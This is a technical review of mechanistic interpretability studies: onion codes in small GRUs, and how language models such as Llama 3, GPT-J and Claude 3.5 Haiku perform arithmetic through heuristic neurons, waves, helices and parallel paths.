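The paper's control experiment complicates this explanation. With 64 channels and no feedback, networks repeated the lists perfectly, and a linear probe could mostly read their storage. A shortage of space therefore doesn't force a network of this size to use an onion code. The code seems to require both a small state and feedback, which makes peeling possible. The 48-channel networks fit the original explanation better, since they did well with feedback and poorly without it.

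### Why the onion edit works on large networks too

The onion edit succeeded 94% of the time in networks of size 1,024, although the swaps had shown that these networks store each position in its own subspace. The two results seem to imply different codes in the same network.

Csordás and colleagues suggest that the reason lies in the gates. In networks of every size, the gates start open and close in order as the list goes on. The formula cannot reproduce a gate that shuts abruptly, but it scales each channel separately, so with many channels fading at different rates it can approximate the effect of sharp gates. They did not test this hypothesis separately, but results from the networks trained without feedback are consistent with it. In those networks, the onion edit's accuracy rises with size: 0.24, 0.41, 0.76, 0.92, 0.96 and 0.98. Networks without feedback cannot use peeling, so at the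 larger sizes the edit must be imitating some other kind of storage.

So a successful onion edit does not establish that a network uses an onion code, because in a large network the edit works with either kind of storage. The claim about the small networks depends on both the edit's success and the failure of the subspace swaps and one-pass probes in those networks.

Networks with 128 channels are harder to classify. The onion edit worked 89% of the time, the pair swap worked 54% of the time, and a linear probe recovered 31% of the lists. These networks may use a mixture, with some channels closing sharply and others fading, but the paper does not examine how they divide their storage.

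### What is non-linear about it

Calling an onion state non-linear can be confusing, because the state is a weighted sum of token vectors. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates two claims that researchers often merge. Linear representation means that the activity is a sum of vectors, one for each feature present. Linear accessibility means that a linear probe can recover each feature from that sum.

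By these definitions, the idealised onion code has linear representation without linear accessibility. "The token a in position 1" contributes the vector (1, 0), and "the token a in position 2" contributes (0.1, 0). Both are fixed vectors, but they point the same way, so no linear probe can separate them. Garg and colleagues list the onion code among the alternatives to the linear hypothesis that still need a formal treatment, but they do not make this classification.

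They prove that storing features so that a linear decoder can read them takes more dimensions. When at most k of m possible features are present at once, a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k) is enough if any decoder is allowed, but with a linear decoder the number must grow almost with the square of k. In the repeat task, k is at most 9 and m is 270. The theorem leaves out the constants, so it can't predict the size at which a GRU should change codes, but it gives a general reason why a network with few dimensions might store things in a form that linear probes cannot read.

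A similar ambiguity affects a more recent study of the same kind of task. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) trained recurrent networks, including GRUs, with a hidden size of 256 to copy or reverse lists of six tokens from a vocabulary of 20. They modelled the final state as a sum of bindings, each a token vector multiplied by a position vector. When they replaced the real state with this approximation, the networks still gave the right output 99.97% of the time on average.

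This looks like a return to the tidy account, and it agrees with the largely linear storage that Csordás and colleagues found at size 256, but a good fit doesn't rule out an onion code unless the position vectors point in clearly different directions. An onion code is also a sum of bindings, with position vectors that differ only in length. Zhang and McCoy's linear probes were nearly perfect on simple recurrent networks but less accurate at some positions in GRUs and LSTMs, so some positions may be harder to read in those networks.

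### How far the case reaches

Csordás and colleagues studied one task and one kind of network, and found clear onion codes only at the two smallest sizes. The code suits lists that a network outputs in order or in reverse, but it is a poor general memory because the network cannot directly retrieve an arbitrary item. Its capacity also depends on how precisely the computer stores numbers. The networks performed well even with 16-bit numbers, perhaps because many channels held redundant copies, but nobody has established how long a list they could hold.

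The team expects similar codes in LSTMs and thinks they could arise in transformers and in state-space models, a newer family of recurrent designs, but tested none of these. It argues that the possibility is worth taking seriously because large language models also have to fit very many features into comparatively few dimensions. However, the GRUs moved away from onion codes as soon as they had more channels, which is evidence against it.

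Later papers have sometimes overstated the onion finding. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) attributes it to recurrent networks and "reduced-scale LLMs", although Csordás and colleagues trained no language models. Two surveys from 2026 are more careful. Barez and colleagues list the study among several counterexamples and treat the linear hypothesis as an approximation that is useful in some settings. Lee and colleagues also count the study against the strong form of the hypothesis. They propose that any claim about linear storage should name the model, the place in the model, the feature and the data, and specify whether the feature can be read linearly or whether the network uses it in that form.

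The GRUs show why such detail is necessary. For the same task and feature, the answer to both questions is yes at size 1,024 and no at size 64. Saying that GRUs in general store position linearly, or that they do not, would be wrong about some of these networks.

The finding has also influenced tool design. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks another network's activity into a small number of active features, and the usual kind detects them all in one pass. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), which cites the onion code as part of its motivation, introduces a version that works much like peeling. It picks the feature that best matches the activity, subtracts that feature's contribution, and repeats on the remainder. On models that handle images and text, this version recovered structure that standard sparse autoencoders missed, including features that images and text share. That is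 evidence that reading activity in stages can be useful in larger models, but the features it found were not positions stored by magnitude.

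## Arithmetic in language models: removing neurons by the rule they follow

The networks in the earlier cases each learned one small task. A large language model learns arithmetic incidentally, from the sums in its training text, and has too many weights for anyone to follow them all. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked whether such a model calculates by a general procedure or recalls memorised answers. They concluded that it instead uses a bag of heuristics, in which many narrow rules each slightly raise the logits of answers that fit.

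They studied Llama 3 8B and 70B, which Meta released that year with 8 and 70 billion weights, and the older Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. All four had to produce the answer as the next token. The findings therefore concern what these models do in a single pass through their layers, not the written working that newer models can produce before they answer.

### Where the answer appears

In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) had already found roughly where the calculation happens. They gave GPT-J pairs of questions that differed only in their numbers, and patched the output of one attention layer or MLP at a time. Patching the earliest MLPs had a large effect at the positions of the numbers. The other large effects were all at the final token, from attention in layers 11 to 18 and from MLPs around layer 20.

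Some of these parts might carry the numbers and others the result. To separate them, Stolfo and colleagues chose pairs with the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18, so that a patch changed the numbers but not the answer. With these pairs, the late MLPs at the final token fell from 40.2% to 4.4% of the MLPs' total effect (on a logarithmic scale), while the effect of attention stayed in much the same layers. So attention seems to bring the numbers to the end of the prompt, where the late MLPs turn them into a result.

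How the MLPs do this remained open. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) proposed that models combine long waves, which determine the answer's rough size, with short ones, which determine features such as its last digit. Nikankin and colleagues regarded this as part of a broader explanation and objected that the models had received extra training on arithmetic. The objection is only partly fair, because Zhou and colleagues ran their ablations on a model with extra training but also found the waves in GPT-J without it.

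### From a whole model to 3,200 neurons

Each of Nikankin and colleagues' prompts had four tokens: a number from 0 to 300, an operator, a second number in that range and an equals sign. Their running example was "226 − 68 =". Llama 3 has a single token for every whole number below 1,000, so it processes "226" as one token and can output the answer, "158", in one step.

To find the circuit, they patched single attention heads and MLPs with activity from a random other prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". They scored each patch by

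E = ½ × [(P*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P*(r)) / P*(r)]

Here r is the original answer (158), r′ is the other prompt's answer (38), and P and P* are the probabilities before and after the patch. If a patch raises the probability of 38 from 0.01 to 0.02 and lowers the probability of 158 from 0.9 to 0.6, the score is ½ × (1 + 0.5) = 0.75.

Very few attention heads in Llama 3 8B mattered for arithmetic. Three of them served all four operators, and each copied the first number, the operator or the second number to the final token. Addition, subtraction and division needed six heads each, but multiplication needed 20. Together with the MLPs, the heads formed a circuit with an average faithfulness of 0.96.

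Nikankin and colleagues interpret this as 96% of the model's performance, but their measure is lenient. It starts from the ratio of the right answer's logit to the highest logit. If the right answer has a logit of 19.6 and a wrong one has 20, the circuit's answer is wrong, but the ratio is still 0.98.

They next trained linear probes to read the answer from each layer. The probes succeeded only at the final token and only from layer 16 on, so they narrowed the search to the MLPs in the second half of the model. They patched the neurons in these MLPs one at a time and ranked them by effect. They then kept the top 200 in each layer, roughly 1.5% of the total, and set the rest to their average values, which preserved most of the circuit's faithfulness. Across 16 layers, this came to 3,200 neurons for each operator.

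The four operators' sets of important neurons are more alike than the paper implies. It describes about 45% of each operator's important neurons as unique, but on average, two operators shared 54% of the neurons in their two sets combined. If the sets are the same size, about 70% of one operator's neurons also belonged to the other's.

### How weak votes add up to 158

Each neuron in an MLP adds a fixed output vector to the running total, scaled by how active the neuron is. To understand a neuron, we need to know which prompts activate it and which answers its vector makes more likely.

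Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activity over all pairs of numbers. Neuron 12,439 in layer 24, for example, was highly active on subtractions with results between 150 and 180. They then used the logit lens, which applies the model's output weights directly to a neuron's vector, to see which number tokens each neuron promoted. This neuron promoted the numbers from 150 to 180. On "226 − 68 =" it therefore promotes the correct answer, 158, but also 157 and 168.

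Other neurons have to separate 158 from its neighbours. As a simplified example, suppose four rules are active and each adds 1 to the logit of every answer that fits it.

| Rule for the result | 148 | 156 | 158 | 168 | 258 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 150 and 180 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ends in 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Has 5 as its tens digit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Is even | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
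| Total | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Each rule fits many numbers, but only 158 fits all four. The real model adds up many more votes, of unequal strength.

Nikankin and colleagues call neurons of this kind direct heuristics, because they raise the logits of plausible results. Other neurons, which they call indirect heuristics, respond to only one of the two numbers, for instance by activating when the first is even. Their output vectors often don't favour any sensible set of answers, and seem instead to supply information to later layers.

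### Sorting the neurons

After looking through the plots, the team defined five types of rule:

- Range rules cover numbers in an interval, such as results from 150 to 180.
- Modulo rules cover numbers that leave a given remainder. One subtraction neuron responded to results divisible by 8, and the tokens it favoured most included 192, 384 and 288.
- Pattern rules cover numbers with certain digits in certain places, such as 5 in the tens place.
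- The identical-operands rule covers prompts in which both numbers are the same. For subtraction, such a neuron can favour 0.
- Multi-result rules, used only for division, cover a small set of unrelated answers.

A program then compared every neuron with every rule. One rule for subtraction, for example, was that the result is from 150 to 180, which is true of about 4,200 of the possible prompts. The program took the same number of prompts from the top of the neuron's ranking and checked how many of them fit the rule. If at least 60% did, the program gave the neuron that rule's label. For direct heuristics, the ranking also took into account how strongly the neuron's output vector favoured the right answer. A neuron could have several labels.

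The program labelled 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operator, but the 60% threshold is much stricter for some rules than for others. Results from 150 to 180 occur in about 9% of the subtraction prompts, so an unrelated neuron would overlap with that rule by about 9%. The first number is even in about half of the prompts, so a neuron unrelated to evenness would overlap with that rule by about 50%. For the broadest rules, a label may reflect only a weak association with the rule. Nikankin and colleagues chose the threshold by manually estimating false and missed matches.

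### Removing one rule, then a whole set

If the labels are right, removing the neurons for a rule should lower accuracy more on prompts that fit the rule than on prompts that don't. Nikankin and colleagues set all the neurons with a given label to zero and retested Llama 3 8B on 100 prompts that fitted the rule and 100 that did not, all of which the model had previously answered correctly. For most rules, accuracy fell further on the prompts that fitted.

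But the average drop on those prompts was only 29 percentage points, from a starting accuracy the paper gives as 95%. (It is unclear why this was not 100%, since 95% was the model's accuracy over all prompts.) The paper offers two reasons for the small drop. Some neurons miss many of the prompts their rule covers, so removing them has no effect on those prompts. Each prompt also draws on several kinds of rule, and the remaining neurons may still favour the right answer. In the table above, 158 would still be the top answer without the rule for even numbers, but without the tens-digit rule it would tie with 168 and 178.

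Both reasons are plausible, but they make the account harder to refute, since a large drop would support it and a small drop would be attributed to redundancy. A second ablation gave a better test. For each prompt, the team listed every rule that fitted its numbers or its true result, and removed the neurons that best matched those rules. For comparison, they removed the same number of neurons chosen at random from those whose rules did not fit the prompt. Accuracy fell much further when they removed the matching neurons, in both the 8B and the 70B model. In Pythia, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

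This result is good evidence that the labels identify neurons that a particular answer depends on, but weaker evidence that the model has no general procedure. The labels for direct heuristics favour neurons that strongly support the right answer, and removing such neurons would hurt performance regardless of what activated them. The comparison was also weak, because neurons whose rules don't fit a prompt may hardly be active on it. A stronger comparison would remove neurons that support the right answer equally strongly but match no rule.

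### When the answer is wrong

A bag of heuristics could fail on a prompt because too few rules apply, or because the rules that apply add too little to the right answer's logit. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that Llama 3 8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The prompts it got wrong had more matching neurons on average, but those neurons added slightly less in total to the right answer's logit.

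They concluded that weak support is the main cause of errors. The difference was small, though, and the measure doesn't account for other answers. A model answers 168 instead of 158 when the logit of 168 is higher, which can happen even if 158 has as much support as usual. The gap between the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one would be more informative.

The choice of prompts also limits what the study can explain about errors. Nikankin and colleagues used only correctly answered prompts to find the circuit and its important neurons, in order to reduce noise. Neurons that regularly push the model towards wrong answers could therefore have escaped the search. In the two older models, the excluded prompts were the majority for every operator except division:

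| Accuracy | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
| Llama 3 70B | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% |
| GPT-J | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% |

The division figures overstate the older models' ability, because the answer to about half of the division prompts is 0 (remainders are ignored). The paper reports similar neurons in all four models, but its finding for subtraction in Pythia is based on the 4% of prompts that the model could answer.

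### The rules during training

Pythia's developers published copies of the model from many points in its training, so Nikankin and colleagues could check whether the heuristics had replaced some earlier method. They examined a copy from every 10,000 steps, starting at step 23,000 and ending with the final step, 143,000.

Neurons acquired their final labels gradually during training. Earlier in training, the model also had heuristic neurons that later lost their labels, but these mattered less. Neurons that kept their labels to the end accounted for 79% of the heuristics' total contribution on average. Removing the neurons that matched a prompt greatly hurt the model's performance at every point tested, so there was no sign of another mechanism that later faded.

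This differs from grokking in modular addition, but the analysis began at step 23,000, the earliest point at which Pythia was reasonably good at arithmetic, so it would have missed any brief memorising stage before then. Pythia also remained poor at addition and subtraction to the end of training, and a model that learned them well might have developed differently.

### What activates a rule

A label such as "results from 150 to 180" describes when a neuron is active, but not how the model activates it. The neuron can respond to the result only if its input already depends on both numbers in the right way. A weighted difference between the sizes of the two numbers could be enough for it to respond to a rough range. It is harder to see how a neuron could respond to results divisible by 8 without a fairly precise calculation in earlier layers.

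Nikankin and colleagues did not trace the weights that produce these responses, so earlier steps may calculate the result more systematically, and the heuristic neurons may then translate it into answer tokens. The linear probes' failure before layer 16 is only weak evidence against this. Accounts based on circles and helices are attempts to describe the missing calculation.

The paper acknowledges that its categories are another weak point. People chose the rules after looking at plots, so they chose patterns that people recognise. The team found no pattern in the 9% of neurons left without a label, even though these had ranked among the most important. Labels can also be approximate. The program tried only certain intervals, so a neuron that responds to numbers from 105 to 205 would get the label "100 to 200".

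### Digits inside a single token

People subtract 68 from 226 one column at a time, but Llama 3 receives "226" as one token rather than three separate digits. Nikankin and colleagues warn that a model with a separate token for each digit might work differently.

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found signs of column-by-column processing even in models with multi-digit tokens. They looked for neurons whose activity depended on the sum in a single column, such as 7 + 1 in the units, and swapped those neurons' activity between prompts. In one example, the base prompt was 347 + 231 = 578 and the other was 261 + 512 = 773. Swapping the activity of the units neurons should change the base prompt's answer from 578 to 573.

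In Llama 3 8B, swaps of this kind changed the model's answer to the expected mixture in 51% of additions for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. The rates in the 70B model were 24%, 15% and 33.5%. The groups of neurons were also large, averaging 60.3% of the neurons in a layer in the 8B model, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues had kept.

Baeumel and colleagues suggest that heuristic neurons may be parts of these digit groups. In a small sample, they found a neuron for even results in the units group and one for results from 900 to 999 in the hundreds group. This fits many of the rules, since the last digit determines whether a number is even and its remainder when divided by 5. It doesn't fit all of them, because Nikankin and colleagues also labelled neurons by remainders for divisors such as 7 and 13, which depend on every digit.

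The main experiments also used only sums without carries. When a swap should have carried a 1 into the next column, the model mostly changed the target digit and left the next one unchanged, so some other part of the model must handle carries. "226 − 68 =" requires borrowing in both the units and the tens, so it falls outside the cases that the digit groups explain.

Gemma 2 9B, the only model Baeumel and colleagues tested that has single-digit tokens, has a different task because it outputs the hundreds digit first and can leave the rest for later steps. At that first step, they found a large group of neurons for the hundreds digit and none for the units digit. They did not sort Gemma's neurons into Nikankin and colleagues' rule types, so whether models with single-digit tokens also use a bag of heuristics is still open.

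### The same sum in symbols, words and code

If heuristic neurons do the arithmetic, they should also do it when the same sum is written in another form. Stolfo and colleagues had found an early sign of this in GPT-J. Half of the 400 most important neurons in one late layer were the same for sums written in numerals and in number words. Only about 22% were shared with a task that required finding a number in the prompt without calculating.

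Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested the idea in Llama 3 8B and two smaller Llama 3.2 models. They wrote each problem in symbols, as a word problem and as Python code, and ranked the neurons in the late layers separately for each form. The three rankings agreed most among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. Removing the shared neurons badly hurt performance on every form, while removing random neurons had little effect.

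The models sometimes solved a problem in one form and failed in another. For instance, Llama 3 8B got 96.9% of multiplications right in code but only 75.4% in symbols. When the model solved a problem in code or words but failed it in symbols, Naganna and colleagues copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This repaired more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80 to 85% of the multiplications. Copying the activity of random neurons repaired almost none.

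They infer that the failures come from the wrong activity in a shared circuit, not from a separate circuit. The repairs show that the same neurons can deliver the answer in each form. But the copied neurons are late ones, and by then the successful run has probably already computed much of the answer, so copying them may simply transfer it. The repairs therefore give little evidence about what went wrong earlier in the failed run.

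The rules carried over less well than the neurons. In Llama 3 8B, an average of 30.6% of the labelled neurons had exactly the same types of rule in all three forms, from 53.9% for addition to 20.1% for multiplication. This is far above chance, which for addition was about 5%, and many of the other neurons had partly matching labels. Still, a neuron's rule often depends to some extent on how the problem is written. For division, only 424 of the 768 shared neurons got a label, so the rule types cover some operators much better than others. Like the original study, this one used only correctly answered prompts to find its neurons.

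### Newer models and other tasks

Studies of newer model families support parts of the account, but none of those discussed here repeated the central experiment of removing neurons by rule. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, compared circuits in three Qwen3 models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. Sums written in numerals and in number words used similar circuits, while merely spelling out the same expressions used different ones. This agrees with the finding that arithmetic circuits carry over between forms, but the study examined whole attention heads and MLPs, so it could not test for heuristic neurons.

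*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), by Feucht and colleagues, reports a much more compact mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B, in which 28 neurons in layer 18 carry out a form of base-10 addition. The model reuses these neurons for questions about hours, months and weekdays. This mechanism could exist alongside a bag of heuristics, but it would be hard to describe the mechanism itself as a collection of unrelated rules.

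*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea of heuristics beyond the four operations to comparing quantities. The study asked Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. An exact method would convert both to the same unit. The models made most of their mistakes when the two quantities were close, and in such pairs the larger number often came with the smaller unit.

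Sasaki and colleagues tried to predict how strongly a Qwen3 model preferred one metric length over another when comparing the two. When the lengths were close, the true difference between them explained only 2.2% of the variance in the model's preference, while two crude cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explained 76.3%. This is strong evidence that crude cues drive the model's choices when the lengths are close.

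Their interventions suggest a narrower claim, that the model compares numbers with numbers and units with units before combining the results. Swapping activity that represented these two differences steered the answer better than swapping activity for the two converted quantities. However, the differences in this test were logarithmic, and adding them gives exactly the right answer. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the numbers contribute about +1.96 and the units −2, so 1.2 m is larger. A model could follow those steps precisely and make no mistakes, so the evidence for heuristics comes from the crude cues and not from the swaps. Sasaki and colleagues say that their methods do not completely rule out other explanations.

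## Arithmetic in language models: circles, helices and parallel paths

Nikankin and colleagues proposed the bag of heuristics in October 2024, between two more orderly accounts of the same kind of task. In June, Zhou and colleagues had described addition as a sum of waves. In February 2025, Kantamneni and Tegmark argued in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that language models add using the Clock, the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found in a tiny network. This last account was the tidiest of the three, and it covered two of the models that Nikankin and colleagues had studied, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B.

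The accounts may be compatible, because a neuron that favours every answer ending in 8 could be one of many separate rules or part of a circle with ten positions, one for each final digit.

### Long waves and short waves

Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer OpenAI model, further on sums of numbers up to 260, until it got 99.7% of unseen sums right. They then used the logit lens to see which answers each layer favoured. On "Put together 15 and 93", many MLPs raised the logits of all numbers near 108. The MLP in layer 33 favoured even numbers, and the attention in layer 40 produced strong waves in the logits, with periods of 5 and 10 numbers. The waves add up to a maximum at 108 because the long ones have a broad peak around it and the short ones have many sharp peaks, including one at 108.

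The team filtered these waves out of the layers' outputs to test whether the model needs them. "Long" here means a period of more than about 10.

| Accuracy after removing | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long waves | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short waves | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The model's errors fit this explanation. Its answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 without the MLPs' long waves, but still had the right last digit. Removing attention's short waves instead made the answers off by less than 6.

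Zhou and colleagues concluded that MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer and attention mainly determines its remainders. The last column suggests a less clean split, because removing a type of wave from both the MLPs and attention did far more damage than removing it from either one. The filters also don't show where the model computes the waves, since an attention layer may pass on a result from an earlier MLP.

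The waves come from ordinary training on text. The same model trained only on addition, from a random start, developed no short waves and reached 94.4% accuracy. GPT-2 small, a smaller model, reached 54.0% from a random start but 100% when the team gave it number embeddings from a model already trained on text.

However, waves in the embeddings are weak evidence by themselves. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the same periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. When they trained a transformer and an LSTM on the same data, the LSTM's embeddings had the stronger wave of period 10, but a linear probe could read a number's last digit only from the transformer's embeddings.

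A small example based on their proof shows how this can happen. Suppose a network stores each number below 100 as its last digit plus B times its tens digit. Whatever B is, each last digit has a different average code, so the wave of period 10 is always present. If B is 0.01, numbers with the same last digit have codes that are close together, but if B is 1, the numbers 9, 18 and 27 all have the code 9, so the code doesn't determine their last digits.

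### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested models on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% of them right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. The two older models had done far worse in tests by Nikankin and colleagues, who used numbers up to 300 and no instructions in the prompt.

The proposal is that a model's activity for a number a is a fixed mixture of nine quantities: a itself, and a cosine and a sine for each of four periods T.

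a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

With one period, these quantities trace a helix because the number's position goes round a circle while moving along a line. With four periods, there are four circles and one shared line.

To see how such a code can identify an answer, suppose the right answer is 95 and each circle gives a candidate c a score of cos(2π(c − 95)/T).

| Candidate | 85 | 90 | 93 | 94 | 95 |
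|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Period 5 | 1 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 |
| Period 10 | 1 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Period 100 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Total | 3.81 | −0.05 | 1.49 | 1.12 | 4 |

The closest rivals are 85 and 105, which are both off by 10. The candidate 195 would also score 4, so the model needs the line, or a longer wave, to rule it out.

Of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether failing to carry could explain the low answers, but these were not significantly more common when the last digits added up to more than 10. The errors are not evidence for a helix over a bag of heuristics, because a rule for the last digit combined with a rough rule for size would also produce them.

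The better evidence comes from activation patching. Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in a sum, ran GPT-J on the new sum, then pasted in either the real activity for the original number or an approximation of it. They measured how much each version raised the logit of the original answer, using the best layer for each.

| Pasted in | Rise in the logit |
|---|---|
| The real activity | 8.34 |
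| The helix | 7.21 |
| The circles without the line | 6.83 |
| The nine largest principal components | 6.13 |
| A polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix did better than even the first nine principal components, the directions in which the activity varies most. It also worked for numbers left out of the fitting, whereas a helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. GPT-J therefore seems to use something close to this helix when it adds.

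The helix is a less complete description for other tasks. Principal components did better when GPT-J divided by 5, multiplied by 1.5 or solved x − a = 0, so these tasks may depend on structure the helix leaves out.

### From a helix to a Clock

Knowing how a model represents numbers does not explain how it adds them. Kantamneni and Tegmark base their case for the Clock on activity at the last token, where the model produces its answer. A helix for the sum a + b approximated that activity well, and at some layers its nine quantities did better than 27 principal components.

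They then described GPT-J's calculation in four steps:

1. The model represents a and b as helices at their own positions.
2. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into logits.

The inputs to the important neurons matched this division, varying mainly as waves in a and b in the earlier MLPs and mainly as waves in a + b in the later ones. When the researchers replaced these inputs with fitted waves, the neurons kept about 75% of their original performance.

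The addition happens in step 3, which nobody traced. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that GPT-J multiplies cosines and sines, as the Clock requires, but acknowledge that they could not isolate the multiplication. A helix for a + b would also appear if the MLPs used the Pizza's midpoints, or if they looked up memorised sums and wrote the results onto circles. The experiments support a claim about how the model stores its inputs and result, but they don't show how it computes the result.

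The paper includes caveats that its title leaves out. It says the Clock "could be one method of an ensemble". The helix for a + b had less effect in Llama 3.1 8B, and the paper notes that the neurons Nikankin and colleagues found in a closely related Llama model behaved differently from those it observed in GPT-J.

A model that represents input numbers on circles may not represent their sum that way. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports on a small Llama model with extra training in arithmetic. Probes could read the last digit of each input number from the model's activity, but the last digit of the sum was almost absent.

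### Two paths to 95

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic described how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They trained a replacement model that imitates the MLPs using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They then traced how the active features influenced one another on this sum, and checked the result by suppressing features in the real model.

The calculation of 36 + 59 runs along parallel paths. On one, features for "about 36" and "about 60" lead to a feature for a sum of about 92. On another, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" lead to one for a sum that ends in 5. Neither path is enough alone, but any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so if the first path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, for example, the answer has to be 95.

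The step from "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" to "ends in 5" goes through a feature for that particular pair of digits, like an entry in an addition table. There is a mathematical reason for such a step. Suppose a neuron adds a number f(a) to a number g(b) and fires if the total is positive. Then

[f(1) + g(4)] + [f(2) + g(3)] = [f(1) + g(3)] + [f(2) + g(4)]

If the neuron fires for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both brackets on the left are positive, so at least one on the right must be too. The neuron then also fires for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which don't make 5. So a single neuron of this kind can detect a particular pair, but it can't detect a sum of 5 in general. Llama's neurons multiply two weighted sums, so this limit doesn't apply to them.

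Suppressing the "ends in 6" features changed the model's answer from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, as we would expect if a separate path supplies it, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. But suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for separate paths than for any exact rule about what happens when one of them fails.

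When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, its reply described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The traced features show no such procedure. The model learned to explain addition from text that people wrote, but it learned to add through a separate effect of training, so its explanation need not match its method.

The replacement model copies the real model's attention patterns without explaining them, so it cannot show why the model attends to these numbers. It reproduces the MLPs' outputs with an error of roughly 20%, and it could arrive at similar outputs by different steps from the real model's. The researchers also named the features and sorted them into groups by hand.

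This account partly resembles both of the others. The two paths are similar to long and short waves, but the researchers described what they found as heuristics that build on one another. Some important features respond to numbers that begin with particular digits, such as 9 or 95, and a few waves cannot capture those features.

### Making explanations compete

Each of these studies mainly tested its own explanation, but Sasaki and colleagues compared several, including the crude cues that predicted Qwen3-4B's choices between close lengths so well. The table gives the share of the variance in the model's preferences that each explanation accounted for.

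| Information used | All pairs | Close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The true difference between the lengths | 69.0% | 2.2% |
| Both lengths converted to one unit | 71.3% | 2.7% |
| The numbers and units, kept separate | 71.4% | 7.7% |
| Which number is larger and which unit is larger | 81.7% | 76.3% |

Every candidate does well when scored over all pairs, because any sensible method picks the greater length when the difference is large. Only the close pairs distinguish the candidates. In the swaps of internal activity, each candidate had the same number of directions, and the losing candidates also beat chance. Sasaki and colleagues claim only that one explanation does better than the others they tried, not that they have identified the model's algorithm.

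The helix and bag-of-heuristics explanations of addition both predict that the model usually answers 95 and that its mistakes are often off by 10. To choose between them, researchers need observations that the two explanations predict differently.

### A modulo rule or part of a circle?

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a heuristic. Sasaki and colleagues call a cue a heuristic if relying on it alone would sometimes give the wrong answer. Each wave in the table for 95 fits that definition, so a model that ran a perfect Clock on several circles would still count as using a bag of heuristics. It is more useful to ask whether the periodic neurons act independently or as coordinated parts of one code.

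A neuron that favours even numbers can be described both as a modulo rule and as part of a circular code, because a circle of period 2 has only two positions. For period 5, the two explanations differ. Independent rules could push the activity in any directions, as long as each raised the right logits. In a circular code, the neurons' output vectors must lie in one shared plane, at angles that match the remainders they stand for, so that their sum points to the answer.

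Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, made this observation for the 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that do base-10 addition. They selected these neurons, about 0.2% of the layer's MLP, because their output vectors lay mostly in the subspace that carries the sum. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Keeping them and removing the layer's other neurons left accuracy at 86%.

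The 28 neurons fell into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The neurons in each group were active at that period, and their output vectors lay in the plane for the same period. For 18 + 4, the outputs of each group shown added up to a vector that pointed to 22 on that group's circle. This is strong evidence that these neurons form a circular code, because unrelated modulo rules would not be expected to line up this way.

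Pasting activity between tasks showed that the model reuses the code outside plain sums. When the team pasted the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", the fourteenth month counting from January. Pasting activity from "six months after August" into a sum produced 14, and sometimes 114. Both numbers have the same position on all six circles, which would explain why 114 sometimes appeared.

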